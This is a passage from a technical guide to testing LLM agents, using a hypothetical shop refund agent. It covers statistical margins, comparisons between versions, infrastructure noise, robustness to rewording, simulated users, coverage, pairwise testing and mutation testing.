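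A perfect score is also uncertain. An agent that fails 6% of requests still has about a 5% chance of passing all 50 independent pairs (0.94⁵⁰ = 0.045). So if the agent passes all 50, the shop can rule out only failure rates above about 6% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of pairs, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 pairs without a failure.

These limits hold only for requests drawn in the same way as the test pairs, and they take every verdict as correct.

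### Why more trials cannot replace new pairs

Suppose the shop has only ten pairs and runs each one five times. It gets 40 passes in 50 trials and reports a Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. But if the agent passed eight pairs every time and failed the other two every time, the 50 trials give evidence from only ten requests. The Wilson interval for eight passes in ten is 49% to 94%.

In Li and colleagues' evaluation, Claude Opus 5 attempted each of the 507 tasks 20 times, for a total of 10,140 trials. Treating these trials as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points. The researchers instead resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 trials together, and got 1.9 points. A single trial per task would have given about 2.1 points, so the other 19 made the pass rate estimate only slightly more precise. The extra trials helped more with Kimi-K3, reducing its standard error from about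 2.2 points to 1.6, because its results varied more between trials of the same task.

Pairs can also repeat one another. A tester who needs 50 pairs might write ten and make five versions of each, with different names and prices. If the agent misunderstands the refund deadline, it will probably fail all five versions of a pair that tests it. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each pair and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same pair. Dividing the total number of pairs by the design effect gives the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative.

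*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ on two benchmarks and found about 0.74 for school maths problems made from templates and about 0.04 for SWE-bench tasks from the same code project. The tester's 50 pairs are equivalent to about 13 independent pairs if ρ is 0.74, and about 44 if it is 0.04. Refund requests that differ only in names and prices are probably closer to the maths problems.

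Drawing several problems from the same template can make scores vary much more. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But this correction needs a fair number of groups. Qiu found that a similar method, which resamples whole templates, also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were only ten templates. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier evaluations instead. Writing pairs that differ in substance is simpler for a small team.

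The test environment can also make trial results correlated. Anthropic points out that if several trials fail because the machine ran out of memory, those are not independent failures of the agent.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

Before a release, the shop usually cares less about the exact pass rate than about whether the new version is worse than the old one. It should run both on the same pairs and compare them pair by pair. Suppose there are 100 independent pairs with one trial each:

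| | New version: pass | New version: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: pass | 88 | 7 | 95 |
| Old version: fail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The pass rate has dropped from 95% to 90% between versions. If the two versions had run on different pairs, the 95% interval for the drop would be 5 ± 7.3 points. Running both on the same pairs narrows it to 5 ± 5.8 points, because pairs that are hard for both versions no longer add noise to the difference. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra trials.

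Even so, the shop can't be sure that the new version is worse. The 91 pairs on which the versions agree don't help decide between them. Of the other nine, the old version did better on seven and the new version on two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 18% of the time.

Repeated trials are more useful for finding which pairs got worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs agents several times under each condition and uses paired tests to find which tasks improved or regressed. This can take more than five runs per version. If a pair passes five out of five runs with the old version and two out of five with the new one, all three failures would still occur with the new version one time in twelve even if the version made no difference. In a suite of hundreds of pairs, a few unstable ones will look like regressions by chance.

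*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a statistically significant result from one run of each agent can't establish that the agents differ, because one run is too few to measure how much each agent varies. This seems too strong when every trial varies independently, since the differences between pairs already include that variation. The objection is fair when something affects a whole run at once, such as a busy server.

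### Computing resources can change the score

The computing resources available to an agent can affect its score. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

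Crashes are part of the explanation. Under the strict limit, the system stopped any task that even briefly used too much memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, this fell to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, since most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. With even more resources, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing many software packages. This works on a machine with plenty of memory, but a smaller one runs out before the agent has written any of its solution.

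The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on the model's servers, but didn't measure this formally. It advises being sceptical of differences of less than 3 points between published coding scores unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

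More trials on the same machine won't remove this kind of error, because every trial has the same limit. The shop can address it by running both versions during the same period on the same machines. Comparing today's score with one saved last month is risky, even if the pairs and the grader haven't changed.

### A rule for releases

Suppose the old refund agent passes 95% of requests, and the shop wants to stop any release that would lower this to 90%. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent pairs:

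*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/*K* + σ²_B/*K*) / δ²

Here δ = 0.05 is the drop to detect. *z*₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and *z*₂ = 0.84 to an 80% chance of catching a real drop of this size. σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances between trials for the two versions. ω² measures how much the difference between the versions' true success rates varies from pair to pair.

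If results for the two versions were unrelated, the shop would need 432 pairs with one trial each. The results are usually related, so it needs fewer. The table assumes that half of each version's variance comes from variation between trials, and that the two versions' success rates on the pairs have a correlation of 0.8. The shop should replace these assumptions with estimates from its own earlier results. The table uses 2024 prices from Yao and colleagues, $0.38 per trial for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer.

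| Trials per pair, each version | Pairs needed | Total trials, both versions | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268 | 536 | $327 |
| 2 | 160 | 640 | $390 |
| 4 | 106 | 848 | $517 |
| 8 | 79 | 1,264 | $771 |

The shop would need 52 pairs even with unlimited trials. The lower rows are also less trustworthy, because the formula uses the same approximation that Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable for small suites.

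Writing the pairs may cost more than running them. If each pair costs $20 in labor to write and check, the 108 extra pairs in the first row cost $2,160 once, while the second trial in the next row adds about $63 to every comparison. Running two trials per pair would then be cheaper for the first 34 comparisons. However, a new pair can also reveal a kind of failure that the old pairs never test.

A reasonable rule for the shop would therefore be:

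- Use about 270 independent pairs with one trial each, or 160 with two.
- Run the old and new versions on the same pairs, machines and days.
- Hold the release if the new version's pass rate is at least 3.5 points lower.

The 3.5 points are 1.96 standard errors of the difference under the assumptions in the table. The rule would stop a release with a true drop of 5 points about 80% of the time. Stopping 90% of such releases would take about 360 pairs with one trial each. If many of the pairs are variations on one another, the shop should multiply the number of pairs by the design effect.

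Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation they observed, detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These calculations account only for variation between runs, so that many runs can establish which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not on coding tasks in general.

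On the same assumptions, a new team running one trial on each of 50 pairs could reliably detect a drop from 95% only if the pass rate fell to about 80% or lower. That may be enough early on, but Anthropic notes that detecting smaller effects in more mature agents may require larger and harder test suites.

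## Does rewording the input change the result?

Each of the refund agent's test pairs opens with one fixed message, but customers might phrase the same request in hundreds of ways. If the shop runs the kettle case 100 times, it gets a precise figure for "The kettle from order 1041 is too big for my kitchen. Can I get a refund?" but learns little about how the agent would respond to a customer who types "1041 kettle refund pls".

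The problem is smaller for a whole suite if the messages come from real customers, because 100 pairs then include many people's writing styles. If one tester wrote them all, in full sentences with the order number near the start, every pair shares that style and writing more pairs the same way won't help.

### Which changes are harmless?

A reworded input is a fair test of the same pair only if the request stays the same. In the kettle case, the order arrived on 20 March and the date is 31 March, so the agent is expected to issue one refund of $60.

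| Change | First message | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "I'd like my money back for the kettle in order 1041. It doesn't fit in my kitchen." | Same |
| Typing errors | "can i get a refnd for teh kettle, order 1041, its too big" | Same |
| Order of details | "Can I get a refund? The kettle's too big for my kitchen. It's order 1041." | Same |
| Format | "Order: 1041. Item: kettle. Problem: too big. Request: refund." | Same |
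| Typing error in the number | "The kettle from order 1014 is too big for my kitchen. Can I get a refund?" | No such order, so no refund until the customer corrects the number |
| Missing number | "The kettle I bought is too big for my kitchen. Can I get a refund?" | The agent asks for the number first |
| Question instead of request | "How long do I have to decide whether to return the kettle from order 1041?" | No refund; the reply gives 19 April as the last day |

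The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the result should change. Swapping two letters in "the" is harmless, but swapping two digits in an order number changes what the agent should do. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that changing one verb in a coding request, from "write" to "discuss", could switch a model from calling a tool to replying in text. That switch seems right, since a user who asks to discuss a function hasn't asked the model to write it.

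A rewording can also make the task easier. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. One machine-written variant says that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

### The early evidence

Research on this began with plain language models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as the punctuation after "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization and the way options were numbered. They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. Larger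 models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the gap. Layout could also change which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how 20 models performed on 39 tasks when the instructions were reworded. They used more than 175 checked paraphrases for a typical task and about 6.5 million test instances in total. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average but raised a larger Flan-T5 model's by 46%.

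Some of this sensitivity came from how the answers were graded. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for many tasks, and Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which of the listed answers the model ranked as most probable. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with an LLM judge, using 12 prompt templates, seven models and six benchmarks. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points under probability ranking and half a point with the LLM judge.

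An average score can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people label the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The researchers take this as a sign of stability, which it is for comparing models. But on the other 27%, a user would have gotten a correct answer with some templates and a wrong one with others.

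### What changes when an agent's user rewords a request

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, had a language model paraphrase 200 requests from a benchmark of tool calls. A manual check of 50 paraphrases found no changes in meaning. The scores of nine models fell by 8% to 19%, but 70–90% of the errors were mismatched parameter values, and the researchers attribute most of the drop to the grader. For example, one paraphrase changed "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL". The agents then passed "Miami, FL" to a weather tool, but the grader's list of accepted values didn't include it.

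Rabanser and colleagues tested full agents. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five variants in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and small typing errors. Their measure of robustness is

*R* = min(accuracy on the variants / accuracy on the original, 1)

Rewording only slightly reduced most leading models' performance on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. It reduced several models' performance much more on GAIA, where agents answer research questions using the web and files. The researchers suggest that a customer-service agent has few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on GAIA it can start the agent on a different search. The latest models did modestly better than older ones. Because the score is capped at 1, it doesn't show whether a model did better on the variants than on the originals, and variants like the one about Paris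 could offset some of the harm from the others.

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, graded their changes by strength. A light change to a request is a minor rephrasing. Stronger ones make it vaguer, add a distracting second goal or introduce a contradiction. They also altered the names and descriptions of the tools. Results for two of their seven models show how much the strength matters:

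| Model and what changed | No change | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, request | 100% | 97% | 87% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, request | 100% | 99% | 89% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, tool names and descriptions | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tool names and descriptions | 100% | 100% | 92% | 85% |

The heavy changes are similar to those in the lower half of the kettle table. The benchmark has only one correct tool call for each request, even a contradictory one, and the model can't ask what the user meant. In real use, asking would often be the right response, so the 51% overstates the weakness.

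Layout and light paraphrase therefore appear to have little effect on recent models, at least when the task leaves few ways to go wrong. It is harder to say how much this sensitivity has fallen. Rabanser and colleagues gave the same test to models from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found only a modest improvement in the latest ones. Neither they nor Hua and colleagues retested the models from the 2023 layout study, and Hua and colleagues found fairly stable accuracy even in small models from 2024. Rewording still matters for open-ended research tasks and for requests that are vague or contain distractions.

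### The system prompt and the tool descriptions

The shop can't control how customers write, but it writes the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that model developers should care about performance across many phrasings of an instruction, while product developers may prefer to compare models using the best phrasing they can find for each. The shop can therefore try several versions of its system prompt and test the agent with the best one, which is the one it will use.

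The studies of templates are the closest evidence here, although they tested question answering rather than long conversations with tools. Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that suited one model were only weakly related to those that suited another, so a prompt tuned for the old model may work poorly with its replacement. That is another reason to rerun the suite after switching models, and even after tidying the prompt in ways that nobody expects to matter.

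Tool descriptions matter most when the agent has to choose between similar tools. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) gave models two identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description, saying that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. An agent that draws on tools from several suppliers could therefore favor the one whose description makes the strongest claims.

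Adding tools can change the result even if the existing tool descriptions stay the same. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added about three related tools to each test case, scores fell by 1% to 8%. One agent with the extra tools was asked for Manchester United's ranking and fetched the whole league table instead of using the tool that looks up a single team.

Simple renaming does less harm. Rabanser and colleagues changed parameter names such as "reservation_id" to "reservationId" and altered the format of dates and times, and most models still performed well. Obscure names cause more trouble but are easy to fix. On 30 tasks with altered tool names and descriptions, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 21 times. When Zheng and colleagues put a plain alias beside each altered name, it succeeded all 30 times. A tool's interface can also change after the agent is in use, even if the tool still does the same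 thing. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies this case. The shop can test for it by running the same pairs with the old and new interfaces.

### Simulated users don't write like customers

When a language model plays the customer, its style affects every message in the conversation. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones, and also scored how closely each simulator's communication style matched people's, using features such as politeness, length and punctuation. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 16 simulators in the main results scored between 22 and 61, while separate groups of people scored 87 when compared with one another.

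A more capable model isn't necessarily better at simulating a customer. On a score combining style, other behaviour, task outcomes and feedback, the best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1 at 76, ahead of GPT-5 at 72, while people scored 93. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or write like humans scored only 47 to 67.

The mismatch also depends on who the customers are. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. They also made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on the hardest ones. A shop therefore can't correct a pass rate measured with simulated users by subtracting a fixed number of points.

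Telling the simulated user how to write helps keep its style consistent throughout a test. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the opening request, they also had the simulated user write its later messages in a matching style. Otherwise, a customer might begin with "need refund asap" and continue in polished paragraphs. For the refund agent, the shop's own support log is the best source of style, and a small trial with real people can show whether the simulated user is realistic enough.

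### Making a set of paraphrases

To test wording on purpose, the shop can give each important pair about five phrasings:

1. List the facts that the expectation depends on. For the kettle, these are the order number and the fact that the customer wants a refund now.
2. Collect phrasings from real messages, and have a language model write more. Make one kind of change in each, so that a failure points to a cause.
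3. Check by program that every number, date and name is still there.
4. Give each new message, without the original, to someone who knows the policy, and ask what the agent should do. Keep the message only if the answer matches the expectation and the message contains no extra help.
5. Run every phrasing several times from the same starting data, and confirm that the grader accepts a correct result for each.

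The fourth step takes the most work, and Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that their method didn't need it. People had judged 90% of the machine-written paraphrases valid on one benchmark and 84% on another, which is good enough for an average over hundreds of paraphrases but not for a worst-case score. If one message in five has accidentally become a different task, it will probably set the worst score, and the shop will try to fix an agent that was right.

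Five phrasings of the kettle case describe one situation, so the shop should group them when it calculates its margin of error, like the near-copies of a pair in the previous section.

### Two agents with the same mean

Suppose the shop runs the original kettle message and the four harmless variants 20 times each on two agents:

| First message | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
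| Paraphrase | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Typing errors | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Order of details | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Format | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| **Mean** | 90% | 90% |
| **Worst phrasing** | 85% | 50% |
| **Spread** | 10 points | 50 points |

Agent B looks perfect to a tester who uses only the original message, but it fails half the time when the customer types carelessly. The mean doesn't show this, and it weights the five styles equally even though customers may not use them equally often. If only 2% of customers type carelessly and the rest write in the other four styles, agent B will succeed 99% of the time. It may also be easier to repair, because all its failures involve careless typing.

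Agent A's 10-point spread is no evidence that wording affects it at all. Identical runs vary too, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on every phrasing would typically show a spread of about 15 points in a test of this size. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, accordingly lists consistency over repeated runs and robustness to paraphrase as separate properties. To separate them here, let *s*² be the variance of the five pass rates, σ² the average variance between trials of the same phrasing, and *K* the number of trials per phrasing. The variance due to wording is then approximately

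τ² = *s*² − σ²/*K*

For agent B, this is 0.050 − 0.003 = 0.047, so its success rate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. For agent A, it is 0.001 − 0.005 = −0.004, which is below zero, so the shop has not detected an effect of wording.

The worst score across phrasings is especially misleading when there are few trials. With five trials per phrasing, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each of five phrasings has about a 35% chance of scoring 60% or lower on at least one. Trying more phrasings also tends to lower the worst score and widen the spread, so the shop should compare agents only on the same set of phrasings. Before acting on a bad result, it should run new trials of both that phrasing and the original.

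### Metamorphic testing

Paraphrase sets require a known right answer for each pair, but metamorphic testing only compares the results of two related inputs. The standard example is a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but does know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so if the program gives two different values, at least one is wrong.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's premise that a paraphrased request should lead to an equivalent tool call can serve as a rule of this kind. For the refund agent, the shop could write several:

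- If the customer rewords the request, the refund stays the same.
- If the price rises from $60 to $90, any refund rises by $30.
- If the order arrived one day later, a customer who qualified for a refund still qualifies.

The shop can then test the agent on old requests from its support log without working out the correct outcome of each. It makes a second version of each request or its starting data, runs the agent on both versions from fresh copies of the database, and checks whether the two final states satisfy the rule. Comparing final states is safer than requiring identical tool calls, which would bring back the problem with "Miami, FL". For the second and third rules, the shop deliberately changes the task, so these tests can catch mistakes that no paraphrase would reveal.

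An agent may break a rule by chance. If it succeeds 90% of the time, two runs of the same message will end with one success and one failure 18% of the time. The shop therefore also needs to compare repeated runs of the original message, and look for rules that the agent breaks more often than those runs differ from each other.

An agent can also follow every rule and still be wrong. For example, an agent that refuses all refunds gives the same answer to every paraphrase, and the rules about price and delivery date never apply to it. Metamorphic tests can search thousands of real requests for possible errors with little effort, but the shop still needs pairs like the kettle case, where someone has decided what the agent should do.

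## How much of the intended task do the test pairs cover?

When someone has to decide the right outcome of every pair, a suite can cover only a small selection of what customers might ask. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) quotes an old maxim that software testing "can only show the presence of errors, not their absence". Suppose the refund agent passes 50 pairs. Another agent that behaves identically, except that it refunds any order the customer calls a birthday present, will also pass unless one of the 50 mentions a birthday present.

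Testers of ordinary software can partly avoid this problem. If the code compares an order's age with 30 days, orders aged 12 and 13 days take the same path through the program, so a test of one is good evidence about the other. A language model will probably treat the two orders alike too, but it has no such visible paths, so the tester can't confirm this by reading the code. The limit that a perfect score puts on the failure rate applies only to requests like those in the suite.

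The shop can, however, measure coverage, which is the share of items on a list that the tests exercise at least once. Deciding what to list is harder than measuring the share.

### What coverage can count

The six original refund pairs do well on some lists and badly on others:

| What to list | What the six pairs exercise | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of request | Refunds, one general question | Damaged goods, two refunds at once |
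| Policy rules | Every rule, and both sides of the 30-day deadline | Prices close to the $200 limit |
| Tools and sequences of tools | All three tools; a look-up followed by a refund or a ticket | Two refunds in one conversation |
| Starting states | Single-item orders with no earlier refund | Orders the shop has already refunded |
| Failures of outside services | None | A look-up that times out |
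| Lines of harness code | Unknown until the shop measures it | Probably the code for malformed tool calls |

The suite's coverage is therefore 100% if the shop counts tools and zero if it counts failures of outside services. *AgentAssay* (2026) takes the geometric mean of five measures, including the share of the intended language models that the team has tested. If any measure is zero, the mean is zero, so high scores on the others can't hide a complete gap. The separate figures are still more useful, because they show the team what to test next.

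*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) studies the coverage of written rules in skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads for a type of work. The paper rewrites each instruction in the form "when X happens, the agent shall do Y". A run covers the instruction if X happens, whether or not the agent then does Y. For example, one skill tells agents to use Excel formulas for calculated values, so a task that requires no calculated values does not test that instruction.

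The researchers extracted 4,283 instructions from 202 skills and ran five agents on the 87 benchmark tasks that use them. On average, the runs covered only 39% to 46% of the instructions, depending on the agent. Pass rates were a poor indicator of coverage. An agent running on GPT-5.5 passed 53% of the tasks and one running on DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 33%, but both covered about 44% of the instructions. An LLM judge decided which instructions each run covered, and it agreed with people on 89% of a sample.

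Every rule with a condition needs a test on each side of the condition, as the refund deadline has. In one domain used in *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a banking agent may change an account only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. Testing both sides of this rule takes one customer who gives two correct details and another who gives only one. The paper's system talks to an agent, extracts the rules the agent mentions, and writes tests for them. It wrote about 300 tests in each of four domains, but covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of the rules it reached.

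Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, counted the tools and hand-offs in ten multi-agent systems. For each tool an agent was allowed to use, and each hand-off between agents, a language model had up to five attempts to write a customer message that would trigger it. The model succeeded for 45 of 65 combinations of agent and tool, and for 31 of 41 hand-offs. Most of those it failed to trigger were several hand-offs deep or involved agents with similar jobs. In one system, a request for an explanation in Spanish should have gone to a Spanish-speaking agent, but the first agent answered in Spanish itself. The hand-off happened only on the fourth attempt, when the message suggested connecting the customer with someone who could help in Spanish.

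Kahani and Bagherzadeh also made tools fail on purpose. When a tool returned garbled data, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible reply. The test still passed because it checked only that the agent had called the tool, kept running, given a substantial reply and not shown the customer the raw error. Such checks cover whether the agent ran, but not whether its reply was correct.

Whole sequences of steps are harder to count because an agent can always add another look-up or question. Huo and colleagues list coverage of these sequences as an open problem in testing agents.

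### CheckList's grid of abilities

CheckList, the 2020 method of Ribeiro and colleagues, predates these measures and suits teams that have no written rules to count. The rows of its grid are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. "The food is not poor" should not count as a negative review.
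- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the result one way or not at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message shouldn't make it more positive.

The grid exposed serious faults in three commercial services that classify text as positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the services on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't," and they failed on 90% to 100% of these sentences. These rates don't show how often the services were wrong in practice, because the testers generated the sentences from a template and real reviews contain few like them.

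For the refund agent, the rows might be dates, price limits, missing details and tool failures. In the dates row, the minimum functionality test could check that the agent refuses a refund on day 31. An invariance test could replace the kettle with a toaster of the same price, and the metamorphic rule about a later delivery could be the directional test. Some cells can stay empty, but the tester should know why.

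### Covering combinations

Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. Suppose the shop picks five factors for refund requests:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Days since delivery | 11, 30, 31, 90 |
| Price | $60, $200, $480 |
| Order number in the first message | Given, missing |
| Style of the first message | Full sentences, typing errors, a few words, an extra question, Spanish |
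| First look-up of the order | Works, fails |

The policy doesn't mention failed look-ups, so the shop first has to add a rule for them, such as having the agent try again. There are then 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 240 combinations. The shop could test all of them, but each needs an expectation, and a sixth factor with four values would bring the total to 960.

Combinatorial testing covers every small group of values instead. In its simplest form, pairwise testing, every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. The refund agent needs at least 20 tests for this, because the four delivery days and five message styles alone form 20 pairs, and each test can contain only one of them. Twenty are also enough. Each cell below is one test and gives the price, whether the message includes the order number, and whether the first look-up works:

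| Day | Full sentences | Typing errors | A few words | Extra question | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $60, given, works | $200, missing, works | $480, given, fails | $60, missing, fails | $200, given, works |
| 30 | $200, missing, works | $480, given, fails | $60, missing, fails | $200, given, works | $480, missing, works |
| 31 | $480, given, fails | $60, missing, fails | $200, given, works | $480, missing, works | $60, given, fails |
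| 90 | $60, missing, fails | $200, given, works | $480, missing, works | $60, given, fails | $200, missing, fails |

Suppose when customers write in Spanish without an order number, the agent assumes they mean their latest order instead of asking. Two tests in the last column, on days 30 and 90, cover this case, and both will fail if the agent always makes this mistake. If it makes the mistake only half the time, both tests will pass in one run out of four, so the shop should repeat them.

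Suppose the agent stops applying the $200 limit after asking for the order number and then retrying the look-up, so it refunds a $480 order instead of opening a ticket. The table includes every pair of these conditions (a missing order number, a failed look-up and a $480 order), but no test has all three. The tests with a missing number and a failed look-up are for $60 and $200, and the agent handles those correctly. Covering every group of three values would take at least 60 tests, and even those might miss this fault, because it shows only in a test that also has a valid date. On days 31 and 90 the agent refuses the refund anyway.

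The table also lacks a plain escalation, in which the order is $480, the first message includes a number and the look-up works. Many of the tests in a pairwise suite cover odd combinations, so the shop should also keep its six original pairs.

The case for testing small groups of factors comes from studies of ordinary software. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) reports that pairwise tests could find between 50% and 97% of faults, depending on the study. In one web server, about 40% of failures came from a single value, such as an overlong file name, and almost 90% involved three or fewer values. One fault in a medical device occurred only when four conditions were met together, including exactly 31 elapsed days and a charged battery. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors.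 Agents may be different, since a model reads the whole conversation at once and any detail could matter.

Kuhn and colleagues also describe ten commercial projects in which one small team chose tests by hand and another used a pairwise tool on the same application. The teams that used the tool found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. Justin Hunter, the co-author who ran this comparison, heads a company that specialises in combinatorial testing.

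Adding factors requires few extra tests. According to NIST, the number of tests needed to cover every group of *t* values is proportional to *v*^*t* log *n*, for *n* factors with *v* values each. Twenty factors with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but about 180 tests cover every pair. The harder part is choosing which factors and values to include, because a tool can combine only the conditions that someone has listed.

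### Sampling by usage or by risk

A pairwise suite weights all its values about equally, but customers don't. If the shop wants to know how often the agent serves its customers correctly, it should draw requests at random from its logs, so that common requests make up most of the suite. If it wants to find rare and costly failures, it should choose more of the requests where a mistake is likely or expensive. The same agent can get very different scores on these two suites. The traffic and success rates here are invented:

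| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Agent's success rate | Tests in usage suite | Tests in risk suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refund | 70% | 99% | 70 | 20 |
| General question | 20% | 98% | 20 | 10 |
| Request after the deadline | 7% | 90% | 7 | 20 |
| Order over $200 | 2% | 70% | 2 | 25 |
| Failed look-up | 1% | 40% | 1 | 25 |
| **Expected pass rate** | | | **97%** | **75%** |

Customers can expect correct service about 97% of the time, so a manager who saw only the 75% figure would underrate the agent. But the usage suite has only one test with a failed look-up, and the agent has a 40% chance of passing it. If the shop drew the 100 requests at random instead of fixing the number of each kind, there would be a 37% chance that none of them involved a failed look-up.

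Rare requests can cause a large share of the failures. In 10,000 requests, this agent would mishandle about 70 plain refunds and about 60 requests with a failed look-up, although plain refunds are 70 times as common as failed look-ups. It would also mishandle about 60 orders over $200, and each of those mistakes could cost the shop several hundred dollars.

OpenAI recommends including edge cases and adversarial cases as well as data that match production traffic. Its edge cases include requests in other languages, very long conversations, and tools that return data with unclear names, such as "on" for an order number. The shop should report these results separately, as with pairs taken from past failures, because a combined pass rate would depend on how many edge cases the testers happened to write.

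The shop can get both figures from the risk suite if it knows each kind of request's share of traffic. It multiplies each kind's pass rate by that share and adds the results. With the numbers in the table, this estimate averages 97% and has a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 1.5 for the usage suite. The method works only if the tests of each kind resemble real requests of that kind. Traffic also changes. Kuhn and colleagues note that software which has run for months without trouble can suddenly fail when usage jumps, because new customers bring combinations nobody had seen before.

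### Mutation testing

Coverage shows which rules a suite reaches, but a test can reach a rule without being able to detect a fault in it. Mutation testing checks whether the tests detect faults. The tester plants one small fault in a copy of the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests on this "mutant". If a test that passed on the original now fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived, and the suite would probably miss a similar real fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

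The same method works on an agent's instructions. Suppose the shop changes the deadline in the refund policy from 30 days to 60 and runs the six original pairs without changing their expectations. If the agent follows the altered policy, it will refund the order from day 31 and give the wrong answer to the general question, so two pairs fail. If the shop instead raises the limit for refunds without a ticket from $200 to $400, all six pairs still pass, because the only order over $200 in them costs $480. The 20 pairwise tests would miss this fault too, so the shop needs to add a test with an order for $201.

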